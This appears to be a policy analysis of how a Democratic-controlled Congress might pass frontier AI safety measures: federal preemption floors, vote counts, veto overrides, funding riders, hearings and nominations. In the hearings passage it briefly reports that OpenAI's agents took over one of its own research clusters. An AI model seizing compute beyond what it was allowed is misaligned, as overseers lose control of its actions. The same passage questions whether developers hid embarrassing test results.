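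A federal floor, which lets states pass more protective laws, prevents a weak federal law from blocking a stronger state one. It also takes away most of the relief from state rules that industry was to receive, because California could add duties every year. Courts would have to decide what "more protective" means, which may not be obvious. If one state required faster incident reports and another required fuller ones, either state could claim that its law protects people better.

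Other Democrats may prefer a different bill. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which MeriTalk describes in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 if it asked for more time, to examine a powerful model before release, and would generally have to follow its recommendations. The agency would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. These reviews would come too late to stop an accident during development, which the FRONTIER Act's emergency power could in principle cover.

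### The votes in the next Congress

On 1 December, Democrats had 259 House seats and Republicans had 173, with three undecided. In the Senate, Democrats had 56 seats and Republicans had 44. The table assumes that every member attends and every Democrat votes for a bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 | 0% |
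| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 | 18% |

If Democrats won all three undecided seats, they would need 28 House Republicans instead of 31 to override a veto. The Senate would still be harder, since Trump would need only 34 senators to sustain his veto there.

Winning the support of four Republican senators looks achievable. Wiblin lists Hawley and John Kennedy among those who have pushed for action on AI, and cites polling in which almost 80% of Republican voters want safety rules even if the rules slow development. Winning eleven would be much harder on an issue where the president has taken a strong position. Democrats also will not always vote together, and each one who defects means another Republican vote is needed.

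Recent votes on data centres show these thresholds in practice. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on making data centres pay for the power lines they need. The Senate then voted 57 to 43, three short of the 60 it needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Similar requirements later became law as part of a much larger bill to speed up permits for energy projects. The House passed that bill 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour, and Trump signed it on 3 December. The margin was far too small to override a veto, but Trump wanted the bill. The law does nothing about catastrophic risk, and it may speed up AI development by making data centres easier to build.

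Neither chamber had voted on a frontier safety bill by 5 December, though Obernolte had hoped for a House vote that month.

### Ways around a veto

Congress can still do a lot without the 67 senators needed to override a veto, mainly by putting measures into bills that a president would find hard to veto. The best known is the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within days.

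This year's defence bill is set to include three measures to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final text. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded negotiators to drop a similar measure. Chip controls could slow Chinese developers and so make it easier for American ones to be careful. But the controls place no safety duty on anyone in the United States, and a longer lead helps reduce catastrophic risk only if someone uses the extra time to work on safety.

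Funding bills offer another opportunity. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reports that government funding runs out after 11 December and that negotiators were discussing an extension to late March. If they agree, the next deadline will fall when Democrats control both houses. Wiblin's first choice for such a deal is proper funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing centre. The June draft had proposed $300 million for it over three years. More staff would let the centre test more models and find dangerous abilities sooner, but it still could not make a company cooperate or keep a model off the market.

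A funding bill could also protect state laws by forbidding agencies to spend money on carrying out Trump's December 2025 order. Legisletter's *AI Regulation* lists a separate bill from Senator Ed Markey that would do this. Trump could sign the funding bill to keep the government open and still object to state laws in speeches, but the task force would have no budget to sue over them.

Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can summon executives, demand documents and take testimony under oath. Wiblin would ask OpenAI for a full account of how its agents took over one of its own research clusters, and Anthropic for its evidence that more recursive self-improvement is safe. He would also ask every developer which models it is training and whether it has hidden embarrassing test results. The answers would help officials and could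 shame a company into behaving better. However, a committee cannot order anyone to stop training a model, and Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to criminally prosecute a witness who defies a subpoena. Committees may also get in each other's way. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming chairs were lobbying against a single AI panel in the House to protect their own jurisdiction.

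The Senate can also reject nominees by a simple majority. With 56 seats, Democrats could reject a nominee for commerce secretary who would not take AI risk seriously, though a president can leave many posts to acting officials. Democrats could also extract promises at a confirmation hearing, but these would not bind the nominee once in office.

Some measures might attract enough Republicans to survive a veto on their own. Wiblin thinks a few could get 70 to 90 Senate votes, including a requirement that companies protect their model weights from Chinese theft before they train stronger models. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches. Protecting weights would make misuse by a foreign state or a thief less likely, but the developer could still lose control of the model itself.

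Wiblin doubts that all this would be enough. He wants companies to slow down while their models are near human ability, but thinks Congress won't require that over Trump's objection without another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face break-in. Until then, he wants California to act. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred the state from adding reporting or audit duties for frontier developers, but Trahan's revision would let it add any that its legislators and governor accept.
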